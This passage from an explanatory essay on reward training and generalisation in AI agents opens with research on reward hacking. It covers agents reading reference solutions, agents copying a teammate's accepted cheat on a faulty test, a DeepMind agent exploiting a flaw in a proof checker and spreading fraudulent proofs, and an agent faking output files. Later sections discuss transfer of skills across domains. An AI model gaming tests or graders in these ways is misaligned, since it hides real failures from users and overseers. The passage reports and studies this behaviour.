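The first column may overstate the problem, since an agent that got no warning could reasonably think it was allowed to read any file in its working directory. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The general warning is closer to ordinary use, because developers can forbid cheating but can't list every loophole in advance. Agents cheated more on harder tasks.

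These rates are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in general. When Roth and colleagues ran four of the five models on two other tests of reward hacking, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in one test and at most 2% in the other.

Whether an agent cheats also depends on what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), each programming problem included a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and the instructions forbade agents to get around it. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

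Those figures come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A single accepted cheat had less effect on GPT-5.6 Terra, whose cheating rate rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. Cheating carried over to new problems within a conversation. 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The models' weights never changed, so the cheating spread mainly through the agents' context.

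### A world model of the grader

For an agent in training, the verifier is part of the environment. To write the function with stored answers, the agent must know which inputs the tests will use and that only the outputs count. It can then predict very accurately which submissions will earn the reward, even if it doesn't know how to count pages. Reward hacking can therefore be evidence that an agent has a good world model of the grader, rather than of the task. RLVR may even favour a model of the grader, because the reward depends directly on the grader and only indirectly on whether the software works.

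*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) takes the opposite position, that reward hacking is a "learned shortcut" picked up in leaky training environments and "not a sign of intelligence". A model could use such a shortcut without predicting anything.

Some evidence favours the view that agents model the grader. Vaid's team instructions included a statement that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone that received this statement, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not receive it and had no earlier work to look at. If cheating were a fixed habit, it should not depend so much on being told a fact about the grader. However, the agents may have taken the statement as permission, which is Vaid's interpretation.

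A clearer example comes from a DeepMind experiment reported in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent discovered a flaw in the program that checked its mathematical proofs and saved it to memory as a breakthrough for future runs. Other agents found the fraudulent proofs in a shared library of accepted work, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The first agent had learned by experiment how part of its environment worked and recorded the result for later use, much as the game-playing agents did when they wrote simulators.

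But agents that cheat do not always understand the grader. *Tmax* (2026) describes an agent that accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process. It reasoned that the evaluation probably checked only the final state, so it made placeholder files and filled in the results by hand, but it scored zero. Vaid's agents often copied cheats even when the record showed that the system had rejected them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. An agent that chose its actions by predicting the reviewer's decision would not have cheated.

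An agent that cheats may still understand the task. In another case from *Tmax*, the agent wrote that its solution "cheats" and needed fixing, then submitted it anyway. It evidently knew that its solution didn't do what the task required, so the fault was in its choice of action, not its world model. But the higher rate of cheating on harder tasks suggests that some agents exploit the grader when they can't solve the problem.

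An agent that plans to store the test answers can correctly forecast that the official tests will pass, which complicates training methods that ask for this forecast, as PreVision does. An evaluator could also ask what the program will return for inputs outside the tests and whether that is what the user wants. If the program is meant to return the number of pages needed for eleven items at three to a page, an agent that answered "1, but it should be 4" would show that it understood both its program and the task.

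What a model learns about one grader's flaws is useless with another grader, but the tendency to look for a grader may carry over. In *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to pursue a displayed score. The model kept doing so in domains it had not trained on, and did worse on the real task as a result.

### From software changes to other tasks

Useful skills can carry over too. In an early demonstration from Meta in February 2025, *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct only on fixing GitHub issues. The reward was a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the text of the model's patch matched the human one, or −1 if the answer was badly formatted. The training never ran any code. Wei and colleagues then tested the model on five other kinds of task, along with a version trained by SFT on the same issues and some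 general data.

| Test | Before training | SFT | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2% | 73.2% | 79.9% |
| Using libraries (BigCodeBench-Hard, two versions) | 28.4%, 29.1% | 25.7%, 24.3% | 28.4%, 29.1% |
| Predicting program outputs (CRUXEval) | 61.9% | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| Mathematics, strict answer format | 63.2% | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics, lenient answer format | 70.9% | 71.7% | 73.7% |
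| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.8% |

Wei and colleagues report improvement on all five kinds of task, but the scores for library use did not change. Most of the gain in mathematics came from following the required answer format. The gain shrank from 10.5 points to 2.8 with a more lenient format.

The result most relevant to world models is that the model became much better at predicting what a program returns, although it had never seen a program run during this training. SFT produced nearly the same gain, so the reward can't have been essential. Both methods trained the model to reason about code before writing a patch, and more careful reasoning may explain the improvement, as it apparently did in CWM.

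### What later training runs carried over

By 2026, the gains extended to much harder tasks. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, a training-data company, used their reward to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 coding tasks. Its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks they tried. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8%, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1 it rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. On a benchmark of projects that can take an agent hours, much longer than anything in its training, it completed 5 of 20 projects, up from 1.

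Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the necessary knowledge and learned "a way of finishing work". Before training, the median failed attempt on DeepSWE, a benchmark that asks for new features, passed 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour. On tasks it newly solved, the trained model kept track of every requirement, tested cases beyond those its code already handled, and checked its assumptions. It also took fewer steps, with the median on DeepSWE falling from 150 to 98.

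Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), from the same company, reported a more surprising result in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks that involved documents, spreadsheets and calendars but no software. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 5.8 percentage points, and the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test nearly doubled.

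A model can't learn from spreadsheets and calendars how an edit will affect a particular repository, so the gain must have come from something more general, such as keeping a better record of the current state or checking the result before finishing. Extra checking is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because Yao and colleagues' terminal agent did not improve when they rewarded checking directly. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that its data produces broad improvements, and each of these results comes from a single training run.

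Performance on mathematics seems to improve with almost any kind of reward training. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. All four gained about 20 percentage points on a mathematics test, but performance on logic and puzzles improved mainly with training on the same kind of problem. If training on puzzles improves mathematics as much as training on mathematics does, the model is probably learning to use mathematical knowledge it already had. That would fit the evidence that RLVR often makes existing abilities more reliable.

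Better answer formatting can't explain every such gain. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a small model to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, then tested it on GSM8K's school word problems, which it already answered in the right format. SFT left its score essentially unchanged (83% before, 82% after), while reinforcement learning raised it to 88%.

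In two studies, training on other tasks brought little or no improvement in mathematics. Over 64 attempts, Zhai and colleagues' search agent solved no more mathematics problems after GRPO than before, although this measure could miss an improvement in reliability. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Training on mathematics also helped them pick better programs, but training on programs did little to help them pick better mathematics solutions. The paper attributes the weaker results for code partly to unit tests, which can pass a buggy program or fail a correct one. A noisy verifier may limit how much a model learns in the training domain, and therefore how much it can transfer to other domains.

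### Easy questions that models still get wrong

If reward training produced a fully general skill, the best models should rarely fail at things people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, tests this with 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

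On Humanity's First Exam, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Some of the drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time will give four correct answers in a row only about 89% of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Even so, a failure rate that hardly matters in conversation can ruin the work of an agent that has to get dozens of steps right.

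Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test of visual perception, found that eight models all failed 16% of its items in each of three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added later, led outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested but trailed another model in some, including colour perception.

The number of mugs without steam is easy to check, so the lack of a verifier can't explain these failures. Models may have had less practice with such questions, or reward training may be poor at improving perception. The second explanation fits Zhang, Liao and colleagues' experiment with games, in which GRPO barely changed the part of the network that first processes images. An agent that misreads the screen starts from the wrong state, so even a perfect transition model would give it the wrong prediction.

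### Broad training or separate training for each domain

Most valuable work is hard to verify. For example, nobody can quickly check whether a company's strategy was wise or whether a research programme will succeed. Researchers disagree about whether models trained on checkable tasks will also become good at such work.

Optimists expect general skill to emerge once training environments are varied enough. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) attributes a version of this argument to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but disagrees with it. Amodei compares reinforcement learning to pretraining around the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which could do many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for because its training text was so varied. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer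 of the AI company Zyphra, considers whether models might excel at everything people put into a training environment and still disappoint in the real world. He thinks this is unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises in practice.

Reed argues that a model becomes good only at what it can practise. Code is unusual because the text is the work itself, whereas most writing about business or politics only describes the work. Training on such descriptions is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed doubts that simulation can provide the missing practice, because its designers would need to know what counts as success in a field they don't yet understand, and because customers may have no preferences at all until they have a real product to react to. This resembles Sutton's objection that a program written by people can describe only a small world. On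 this view, models would have to learn most jobs by doing them in the real economy, which is slow and expensive.

Reed also cites how AI companies buy training environments. Mechanize, which builds them, describes each one as a week's work by an engineer to fix a single observed failure. Reed argues that if skills generalised well, companies would not need to buy them one at a time. But a company that expected varied training to produce general skills would also buy thousands of different environments, so these purchases don't show whether skills generalise well.

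The experimental evidence doesn't fit either position neatly. The office training improved coding without any practice at coding, which is hard to explain if every domain needs its own training. But both kinds of work had automatic graders, so the result shows transfer only between checkable domains. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used small models to test transfer beyond such domains. Training with a verifier raised performance on open-ended chat only up to a point, whatever questions the researchers used. Further gains required a reward model, a neural network that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. Training on chat with a reward model also improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

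Open-ended work may therefore need a different kind of reward but not a separate training programme for every job. A reward model measures what looks good to people, though, and a strategy that looks good may still fail. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that models still slow research down where their judgement is worse than a person's or where they can't check their own work well enough. OpenAI's agents perform unevenly even on tasks that a program could check.

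The two sides may also have different kinds of knowledge in mind. Habits such as tracking requirements and testing assumptions can transfer because nearly every long task calls for them. Knowledge of how a particular environment responds transfers much less. A model can't learn from training on software tasks how a hospital's staff will react to a new schedule, though it might learn how to find out.

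Researchers could test the disagreement by training copies of a model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of checkable task while keeping the total amount of training the same. They would then give each copy work in a field that none of the tasks covered, where the outcome becomes known only months later. If Amodei is right, the copies trained on more kinds of task should do better. If Reed is right, all the copies should do about equally badly until they have practised in that field.
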